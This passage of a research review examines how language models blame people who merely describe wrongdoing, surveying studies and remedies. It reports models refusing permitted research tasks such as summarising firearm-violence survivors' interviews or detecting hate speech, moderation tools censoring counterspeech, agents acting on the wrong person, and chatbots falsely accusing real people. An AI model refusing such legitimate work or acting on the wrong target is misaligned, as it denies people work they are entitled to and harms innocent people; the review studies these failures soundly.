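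Asking the models for their impressions worked badly. The researchers had each model write messages in the style of people with traits such as "friendly and lazy", and then asked it to rate the senders. When they presented the sender as the user, the ratings matched the intended warmth 48% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, because the models strongly favoured positive answers. When they asked about the author of a text instead, the ratings matched 62% to 81% of the time. If a whistleblower asks a chatbot what it thinks of them, a kind answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model will treat them.

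Probes were more reliable. Each of three open models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, wrote 274,830 messages based on 131 traits related to warmth and 104 related to competence. Probes trained on the models' activations distinguished high from low warmth with 80% to 90% accuracy and high from low competence with 75% to 85% accuracy. Four people who compared pairs of the messages mostly agreed with the intended traits.

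The probes' readings also predicted how the models responded to messages from real users. A larger model gave higher marks to responses when the probes had scored the user's message as warmer or more competent. Responses to messages that seemed less competent contained more hedging. In the statistical model that Deas and McKeown fitted, raising the competence score from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected number of hedging words by

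e^b

where b was between −0.69 and −1.18, depending on the model. That means 50% to 69% fewer hedging words. These are correlations, so the impression need not have caused the difference. A vague question could both look less competent and call for a more cautious answer.

Some of these impressions depended on features that reveal nothing about a person's character. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored tweets in African American Language, a variety of English, lower on both warmth and competence than tweets in the English of white Americans. The gap remained when the researchers compared texts with matching content, and it was larger for competence.

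None of this is trait transference, because the low-warmth messages imitate unkind writers rather than people describing unkindness. In one, the sender predicts that the chatbot will offer only generic nonsense or try to sell something. A whistleblower might instead write politely, "My manager is falsifying safety records. Whom should I tell?" Researchers could run the probes on this message and on one in which the manager is correcting the records. A lower warmth score for the first message would suggest transference, but it might only reflect the word "falsifying". A simple classifier that ignored word order was much better at detecting warmth than competence, so word choice alone reveals a lot about the intended warmth.

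*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six newer models on a different judgement about writers, matching three exam answers to labels that gave the writers' ages and genders. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" on a college biology exam. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The models also had to state how confident they were. Guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

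| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Teenager's answer attributed to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

Lee included GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for comparison. The other five were leading or nearly leading models in mid-2026, so age alone doesn't explain the large differences between them. Without the labels, every model did much worse. Even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an acceptable estimate of the teenager's age only 33% of the time.

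Small changes to the prompt affected some models' accuracy. A sentence reminding the model that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered its accuracy from 94% to 69%. If prompt changes have similar effects on how models judge people who describe wrongdoing, telling a model that Weber covers trials for a living might help, but describing her newspaper could introduce a new stereotype.

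Lee also told the models the right answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, although it had been the least accurate and the most confident. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's fluent account of its own bias in place of measuring how it rates people like Weber.

The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because their style was misleading, and no people attempted the task for comparison. It shows that some recent models confuse how a person writes with who that person is. The students were writing about themselves, so the study can't show whether the models also confuse a writer with the people in the writer's story.

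### Quoted words treated as the speaker's own

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Quoting someone also mentions their words. If Weber reports that Brandt told a widow "I know where your children live", Brandt used those words to threaten her and Weber only mentioned them. Threatening someone is an act, so a system that attributes the threat to Weber makes a describer error.

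Moderation software usually labels a text rather than identifying a wrongdoer. But if it labels Weber's report as a threat and a platform removes the report, she still bears the consequences.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in counterspeech, which challenges hate speech or misinformation and often repeats part of it. One reply, for example, repeated the claim that a COVID-19 vaccine was an experimental gene therapy in order to correct it. The researchers gave language models harmful statements, each paired with a reply written by an expert, a social media user or a recruited participant.

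GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. When asked whether a reply was itself harmful, it wrongly classed 8.9% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, Google's widely used moderation tool, flagged 20.0% of the replies to hate speech as toxic.

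The two kinds of mistake tended to occur together. GPT-4 classed 15.8% of replies as harmful when it had failed to recognise the mention, compared with 4.5% when it had succeeded. Some replies may have been harder in both tasks, so this doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other.

GPT-4 misclassified replies more often when they contained quotation marks, which reporters use routinely. Among replies to hate speech, it misclassified 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. Only seven of these replies seem to have contained quotation marks, but the pattern was similar for replies to misinformation, at 25.0% and 9.8%. The error rate also varied with the group under attack, at 12.2% for replies defending Jewish people and zero for those defending disabled people.

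Gligorić and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through the prompt. They defined use and mention, told the model that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, and gave examples. In the full version, they also asked the model to reason step by step and decide whether the language was used or mentioned before classifying the text.

| GPT-4's result | No teaching | Definition and instruction | Examples | Full version |
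|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies wrongly classed as hate speech | 8.9% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Actual hate speech caught | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Replies wrongly classed as misinformation | 10.2% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Actual misinformation caught | 92.0% | 89.6% | 86.1% | 89.6% |

The full version reduced the wrong classifications by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, and the model missed only slightly more of the harmful statements. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the result shows that a model may be able to make the distinction and still fail to apply it unless prompted.

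But definitions don't help every model. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Some of the slurs were reclaimed, which means that members of the group they insult use them among themselves to express pride or affection. These writers are using the slur rather than quoting it, but the software again has to take into account how the person is using the word.

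WildGuard, a moderation model that checks conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed slur as harmful and nearly every hateful one, so it hardly distinguished between them. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models also began to repeat words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they chose.

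The definitions can raise a model's score by more than they improve its judgement. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, had an F1 score of 0.45 for recognising reclaimed slurs, which rose to 0.64 after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language was allowed. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for hateful posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient. Tests of a filter that stops flagging crime reporters should therefore also check that it still catches real threats.

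### Removed posts and refused requests

Commercial moderation tools have made similar mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries in 2024 to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They found that the services flagged too much counterspeech and often relied on words for groups of people. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, a Google service classed 385 as toxic. Someone reporting an antisemitic attack has to use some of the same words as someone supporting it.

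*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites accounts from members of marginalised groups who said that platforms removed their posts discussing hate speech but left the hate speech itself online. The accounts don't establish how often this happens, or whether software or human moderators made the decisions.

Refusals can also affect people who describe violence they have suffered. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. Many of the prompts explained that the purpose was to research survivors' experiences. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. For some of the men, the refusals excluded up to 65% of what they had said.

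The models most often justified their refusals by saying that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. In some cases they declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the speakers were victims of that violence. The models almost always refused when the n-word appeared, even though the men weren't using it as an insult.

A model that refuses a survivor's request may only be reacting to words such as "shot", and might have refused a police report of the same event, so a refusal doesn't show that the model judges the survivor unfavorably. The models tested had only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so their refusal rate is also a poor estimate of a leading chatbot's.

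Larger models have refused such tasks too. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined 22.2% of samples in a test of hate speech detection. It refused harmless material, such as satire and condemnation of hate, as well as hateful posts. The rate fell to 6.5% when the prompts explained the context and presented the task as judging content, not producing it.

There seem to be no comparable figures for journalists. Researchers could get some by writing the same account of a crime in several voices, including a victim's, a reporter's, a police officer's and the culprit's. A model that refused every version equally often would be reacting to the subject matter, whereas one that refused the reporter more often than the police officer would be reacting more to who was speaking.

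### A direct test

A test for trait transference has to separate the effect of describing wrongdoing from the effect of appearing near it. It therefore needs a text with a describer, a subject and a bystander, whose names all appear equally often. This invented text names each person twice:

> Anna Weber, Karl Brandt and Jonas Thiel live on the same street. While Thiel waited outside, Weber told a neighbour that Brandt had kept money meant for widows.

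The text doesn't mention anyone's occupation, so opinions about reporters or lawyers can't affect the result. Weber's name is closer than Thiel's to the description of the theft, and this might affect the result. In half of the texts, the second sentence should therefore read "Weber told a neighbour, while Thiel waited outside, that Brandt had kept money meant for widows." The order of the names in the first sentence should vary too.

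The names also need to rotate through the roles. Three names can fill three roles in six ways, and each name fills each role twice. Averaging over all six versions removes the effect of any reputation a name has from the model's training.

The memory tests that psychologists use don't work for a model that has the text in its prompt, because it can reread the text. Researchers could instead ask the model to rate one person on one trait, from 1 (not at all dishonest) to 7 (extremely dishonest), in a new conversation for each rating.

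A model might always answer "2" even if its probabilities change. If researchers can see those probabilities, they can calculate an expected rating:

expected rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the expected rating is 2.3. If a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers could ask it many times and average the ratings.

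Transference is then

T = describer's rating on the implied trait − bystander's rating on the implied trait

A positive T could still mean that the model rates the describer worse in every way, perhaps because speaking ill of a neighbour seems unpleasant. To check this, researchers would repeat the ratings with a trait that is equally negative but has nothing to do with the story, such as laziness. A separate group of people could confirm beforehand that the two traits are about equally bad. The difference on the unrelated trait is

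G = describer's rating on the unrelated trait − bystander's rating on the unrelated trait

and T − G is the part of the effect that is specific to the implied trait. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Role | Dishonest | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Describer | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Bystander | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Here T is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 and G is 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2, which leaves a specific effect of 0.4. If the describer had scored 3.1 for laziness, G would also have been 0.6, and the result would suggest general dislike instead of transference. The subject's high score for dishonesty suggests the model understood the story.

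Semantic leakage should affect the bystander as well as the describer, so subtracting the bystander's rating removes much of it. To measure the leakage, researchers could add a version in which Weber says that Brandt bought some stamps. If the bystander's dishonesty rating is 2.1 in that version and 2.4 in the original (these numbers are also invented), the mention of theft has raised the bystander's rating by 0.3.

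The test should include traits other than dishonesty, because it can be reasonable to doubt an accuser's honesty. Stories in which Weber describes clumsiness or generosity would avoid this problem.

The researchers would also need to ask the model, in separate conversations, who kept the money. If it names Weber, it has made an ordinary describer error, which would explain a bad rating of her honesty. They could report the results for all the stories, and separately for those in which the model reliably names the right person.

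The test needs many different stories, because asking about one story a thousand times only gives a precise measurement of that story. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of stories is

n = (2.8 × s / m)²

where m is the average specific effect and s is its standard deviation across stories. If m is 0.4 and s is 1.0, both invented, the researchers would need about 49 stories. An effect half as large would take about 196.

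Chatbots might give everyone the same polite rating, as the models that Deas and McKeown questioned tended to do with users. To make this harder, researchers could force a choice by asking whether Weber or Thiel should look after the street's repair fund. They could ask with the names in both orders and compare the answers with those for the story about stamps. This would also show whether a small difference in ratings affects a decision.

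This kind of test measures only how a model responds to text in its prompt. To find out whether years of bylines in the training data have a similar effect, researchers could train models on stories about wrongdoing, bylined to invented reporters, and collect the same ratings.

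## Which changes to training, sources and filters reduce the error

No study seems to have tested a way to stop language models from blaming people for wrongdoing they only described. Researchers have tested remedies for related errors, such as mixing up the items in a list, inventing facts about someone or emailing the wrong colleague. Some change the model, some change the text it receives, and others check or block what it produces. Even a better-trained model can receive a misleading page, and improving the page doesn't help when the model answers from memory.

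### Training on who did what

Training can change how a model links facts together. In *Seeing to Generalize*, researchers trained a small network on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. For example, the network might read about a red circle and a green triangle, then read that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and have to answer which item is red. It answered perfectly on lists of that length, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists because it had learned to match items by their position in the list.

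The researchers then continued training with pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and later mixed text back in. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so position no longer helped, and the network began to match by content. It kept doing so when given text again. Pictures also take up many tokens, so the researchers added filler to the text to check whether the network had simply got used to longer inputs.

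| Training | Accuracy on longer lists of text |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text with filler, and images | 83.6% |

Filler helped, but less than images did. Full-sized models show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also trained on images, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the text model it came from. This comparison is less controlled because the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

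Matching by content should make a model less likely to attribute one defendant's crime to the next in a round-up of court cases. It would help less with "Weber reported that Brandt defrauded widows", where both people are connected to the fraud.

Developers could address that problem more directly by training on pairs of examples that differ only in who did what. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for speech. Models that process recorded conversations often infer who spoke from the meaning of the words instead of the voice. The researchers used voice cloning to reassign one remark in a real recording to another speaker. The words stayed the same, but the right answer to a question such as "What else did the person who said 'apple' say?" changed, so a model that ignores voices would give the same answer for both versions and get at least one wrong.

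Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion weights, was trained on about 60,000 questions that included such altered recordings. The model had to write a transcript with a label for each speaker before answering, and it was rewarded for both the transcript and the answer. On questions about which remarks came from the same person, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 8.6% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model overall, scored 47.6%. When the altered recordings were left out of training, accuracy on all the reasoning pairs was 43% instead of 60%.

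The improvement carried over to new tasks and to recordings of real people. In 50 conversations about two speakers' preferences, the trained model picked the right speaker's preference 98% of the time, while the original model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The trained model's scores fell on all eight general tests, mostly by a little.

The written equivalent would pair "Weber reported that Brandt defrauded widows" with "Brandt reported that Weber defrauded widows". Nobody seems to have published that experiment. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) covers the related task of labelling who did what in a sentence, and the model did considerably better when given descriptions of verbs and their roles. But a model that correctly labels Brandt as the one who defrauded widows when asked to may still not use that information when someone asks about Weber.

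Training that improves a model's answers on one kind of text can also make them worse on another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 correct judgements to a model's fine-tuning data, each about whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to rate the human's messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI's own. A developer who trains a model on the roles in news reports should therefore also test it on interviews, social media posts and court transcripts.

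Laubrock also found that ordinary fine-tuning corrected several models' answers about negated statements. Fresh from pre-training, these models gave answers that did not reflect whether the statements were true, even though probes could detect this in every model tested. Training may therefore fix some errors by teaching a model to use a link it has already made.

### Training a model to decline

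A model that has read Weber's byline hundreds of times but knows nothing about her life should say so. Ordinary training can discourage this. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, then answering earns p points on average, and declining is better only when

p < r

If the reward for declining, r, is 0, guessing always does at least as well as declining. If r is 0.3, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward and found that moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models. Too high a reward would teach a model to decline questions it could have answered.

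In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten open models choose between answering and refusing. Just before each response, they subtracted the model's score for the most likely token to begin a refusal, such as "I don't know", from its score for the most likely token to begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or refused 97.6% of the time. On questions a model could not properly answer, the difference still favoured answering in 27% of cases on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

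In the models, the components that favour answering tend to act early, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later components helped little, even at 1,000 times their normal strength. A small classifier that used the activations of both groups worked better, making the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model and cutting needless refusals by a factor of 2.5.

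Some of the test questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, or without a document needed to answer them. This resembles a search that returns Weber's byline and the charges but not the paragraph naming Brandt. Weber's page differs in that it seems to contain an answer, so a model has to notice that the page is about someone else before it has any reason to decline.

### Adding search results and labels

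Letting a model search the web greatly reduces its errors about well-documented people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* compares hallucination rates with browsing enabled and disabled. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies and checks each fact separately, search lowered the error rate of the reasoning version of GPT-5 from 3.7% to 1.0%, and that of its predecessor, o3, from 24.2% to 5.7%. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may have less to gain.

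Models still make errors when they can search the web. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers questions from real users, 4.5% of the reasoning model's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. Tests that check each fact separately can also miss errors caused by two people sharing a name, as the biography of the two Dick Hanleys showed.

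These figures may not apply to court reporters, because a search for Weber mostly returns her own reports on other people's crimes. Search could even make the error worse for them, if it replaces the answer "I don't know who that is" with a detailed accusation and a link.

One remedy is to label every passage with the roles of the people in the article it came from:

> Written by: Anna Weber, court reporter
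> Accused: Karl Brandt
> Source of the accusation: prosecutors

Each passage would then carry Brandt's name, even if the software had cut off the sentence that contains it. A web page's mark-up often identifies the author, so the first line is easy to fill in. To fill in the second, a person or a model has to read the whole article. If a model did this and wrongly entered Weber as the accused, the mistake would appear with every passage from the article, and the label would make it look authoritative.

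There seems to be no published comparison of answers with and without such labels. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that labels can change what a model does with a text. It measured how often a model pointed out an error in the same passage when the passage was presented in different ways. The rate was about 17% when the passage appeared as the model's own earlier output, 30% with a nonsense label in a system message, and 70% with a label reading "memory". Because the wording of a label matters, a developer could not assume that "byline", "author" and "written by" work equally well.

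A system can also ask the model to list what each person did before it answers, which here would mean listing the actions of Weber, Brandt and Thiel. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the equivalent for pictures of several similar things, asking models to list each one with its attributes first. The rate at which they gave one thing another's attribute fell by 4.36 percentage points in InternVL3 and 3.46 in MiniCPM-V, and both became slightly more accurate overall. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, mixed up attributes more often, and its accuracy fell by 22.58 points. Instructions about use and mention similarly helped GPT-4 but made some other models worse, so a developer would need to test the prompt on the model in question.

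### Checking each claim against its source

Software can also check an answer before the user sees it. A typical checker splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and asks a model whether it does. The checker can then remove claims that fail or send them to a person for review.

The wording of the check decides whether it catches a describer error. Suppose the answer is "Anna Weber defrauded widows". A checker that looks for the same names and topics will find "Anna Weber", "fraud" and "widows" on Weber's page and may pass the claim. A better check has three steps:

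1. Find the sentence in the source that describes the act.
2. Identify who, according to that sentence, did it. If the sentence says only "he" or "the adviser", find the name elsewhere in the article.
3. Compare that name with the one in the answer, and reject the claim if they differ or if the source gives no name.

The last condition matters when a newspaper withholds the defendant's name.

Search results can also improve a checker. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), five Qwen3 models were better at detecting, locating and correcting false statements when given web results. Strong models gained little, and weaker ones, which gained more, could still do worse with search than the best models did without it. The paper warns that search results may be incomplete or poorly matched to the claim, and a search for a reporter's name has the same problem.

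A checker needs a real source to consult, but models sometimes invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the links they gave. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7%. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Invented links are easy to detect automatically, unlike a real but misleading link to Weber's own article.

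For open models, software could also compare an answer with the model's activations. *Legible Failures* used a probe this way to correct wrong answers, but the correction also made some right answers wrong.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

An AI agent uses software to carry out tasks, such as sending emails or changing records, so if it picks the wrong person, it can take a wrong action as well as make a false statement. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested this in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* with 60 office tasks, such as "email Alex about the launch" when there is more than one Alex. They ran five models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, with six ways of organising the agent, for 1,800 runs in total.

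The agents chose the right tool every time, but with four of the six methods they used it on the wrong person or item in 24% to 26% of runs. Showing the agent a list of possible matches made no difference. The other two methods added a rule that had to be satisfied before the agent could act. In its general form, the rule gives each candidate a score s from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request, and allows the action only if

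s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(second) > δ

where τ is a minimum score and δ is a minimum lead. Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, and the user asks the agent to email Anna Weber. If the reporter scores 0.80 and an accountant of the same name scores 0.75, the reporter passes the first condition but leads by only 0.05, so the agent has to ask which woman the user means. In the experiment, instructions in the prompt told the models to compare the candidates in this way, without a separately calibrated score.

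| Method | Right action | Wrong person or item | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act after seeing possible matches | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act only if one match is clearly best | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| As above, and record the evidence for the match | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

In 100 tasks, the rule would stop all 26 wrong actions, but also about 42 right ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible match. Their figures imply that the agent had the information it needed in about 60 of the 68 tasks where it held back, and that the request was impossible to resolve in only about 8.

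The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the simpler methods, which had to act without asking questions. Still, models often guess by default. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on factual questions stripped of the words that identified their subject. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed without warning the user.

An agent could hold back less often if the rule applied only where mistakes are likely or serious. Agents that acted immediately chose the wrong item in every task that depended on dates or times, such as moving one of several similar meetings, but in only 20% of tasks with colliding names and in none with several versions of a document. A company might also let an agent open a file on its best guess but require a clear match before it deletes one.

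These rules deal with name collisions better than with describer errors. Suppose a bank tells an agent to freeze the account of the fraudster in Weber's article. The agent might identify Anna Weber's account with complete certainty and freeze it. To prevent this, the bank would have to require evidence of the person's role, such as the sentence that names Brandt as the accused, as well as evidence of their identity.

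### Blocking a name

The quickest response to a complaint about a false accusation is to stop the system from discussing the person accused. Meta did this after complaints from Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in the United States. According to *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025), Starbuck learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was saying he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was in Tennessee that day. He also says the chatbot accused him of Holocaust denial and said he had pleaded guilty to a crime, although he has never been arrested.

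Starbuck's lawsuit alleges that false statements continued for months after he alerted Meta, and that the company then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. He said this failed because his name still appeared in news stories that Meta included, and users could then ask for more information. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised for the results and for a fix that "didn't address the underlying problem". The two sides later settled, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in AI, as Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. These accounts don't show where the accusations came from, so the case is evidence about blocking a name, but not about whether models attach wrongdoing to the people who describe it.

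OpenAI has blocked names too. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes how Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and the company responded with what he described as a filter that stopped ChatGPT from answering prompts that mentioned him. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, which it does not seem to have done.

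The simplest filter looks for an exact name in the question, and it makes mistakes in both directions.

| Question | What the filter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Anna Weber? | Blocks it | No accusation, but also nothing about her work |
| Who is A. Weber, the court reporter? | Lets it through | The accusation may appear |
| Who reported on the widows' adviser? | Lets it through | The accusation may appear |
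| Which records does the swimmer Anna Weber hold? | Blocks it | A different woman disappears from the chatbot |

Checking answers as well as questions would catch more of these accusations but also block more harmless mentions. A filter could instead look for a name together with an accusation, which would let the chatbot discuss Weber's journalism. The filter would have to distinguish "Weber reported the fraud" from "Weber committed the fraud", or it would make the same error as the model.

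Blocking especially harms journalists, because people search for their names to find their work. It also protects only those who discover the problem and complain. A prepared correction, like the one Microsoft wrote for Martin Bernklau, at least gives users accurate information, but it also covers only one person at a time. The false claims about him had already returned once after seeming to disappear.

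### Correcting or erasing data in a trained model

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights that go further than a filter. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and people can demand that inaccurate data be corrected (Article 16) or, in some circumstances, erased (Article 17). Binns and Edwards think these rights suit victims of false AI answers better than defamation law, because most victims want the statements to stop more than they want damages, and a regulator can act for people who can't afford a lawsuit. Noyb, a European privacy organisation, has used the right to correction to challenge a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT's answers.

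Lawyers disagree about whether these rights apply to the model itself. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data, because they contain only fragments of words and the patterns between them. Binns and Edwards reply that some patterns are information about a person. For example, the model represents "Müller" differently after "Thomas" than after "Gerd", the first names of two famous footballers. Data can also be personal when nobody can read it directly, as with an encrypted file.

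They accept one exception. If a model has never encountered a particular Mia Müller and writes "Mia Müller has lied" only because of how it has seen "Mia" and "Müller" used separately, the statement may not be about anyone. Weber's case would be different, since hundreds of articles include her full name.

Even if the law applies, a company may not be able to comply fully. It has three main ways to change what a trained model has learned:

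- **Retraining** without the data is the most reliable, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request.
- **Unlearning** tries to remove the influence of chosen documents without starting again. It can also damage the model's other abilities. Research that Binns and Edwards cite found heavy losses within the first 0.8 million documents removed. For comparison, Google received about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of that right.
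- **Editing** changes the weights that produce a particular statement. Researchers have changed tens of thousands of facts in one model this way, and the changes survived some rewording of the question, but edits can affect other answers.

Unlearning would suit Weber's case poorly, because the documents that connect her with crime are her own accurate articles. Removing their influence would also remove much of what the model learned about the trials, including who was guilty. Editing looks more suitable, since it could strengthen the fact that she is a court reporter. But an edit might correct the answer to "Who is Anna Weber?" and leave the association intact for other questions. Similarly, the models that learned invented capitals answered simple questions perfectly but got harder ones wrong.

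Researchers can test such methods on invented people, who appear nowhere else in the training data. *FAME* (2025) tests erasure this way, giving each fictional actor a biography with 20 facts, such as a birthplace and a telephone number, and a question about each fact. A similar test could train a model on crime stories by an invented reporter until it falsely accuses the reporter, then measure whether erasure removes that accusation while leaving the model able to name the real culprits.

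Changing a model's weights would not affect what a search engine finds. If Copilot drew its accusations from Bernklau's articles as it answered, an edited model could have received the same articles and made the same mistake. Bernklau also could not have asked the newspapers for a correction, since what they had printed was true. He would have to ask the company to correct Copilot's answers, whatever produced them, and the company would have to choose a remedy that works at the stage where the error arose.

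Binns and Edwards suggest that when complete erasure would badly damage a model, regulators should weigh the harm to the person against the burden of the remedy. Under that approach, a false claim that a reporter abused children would justify much more effort than a wrong date of birth.
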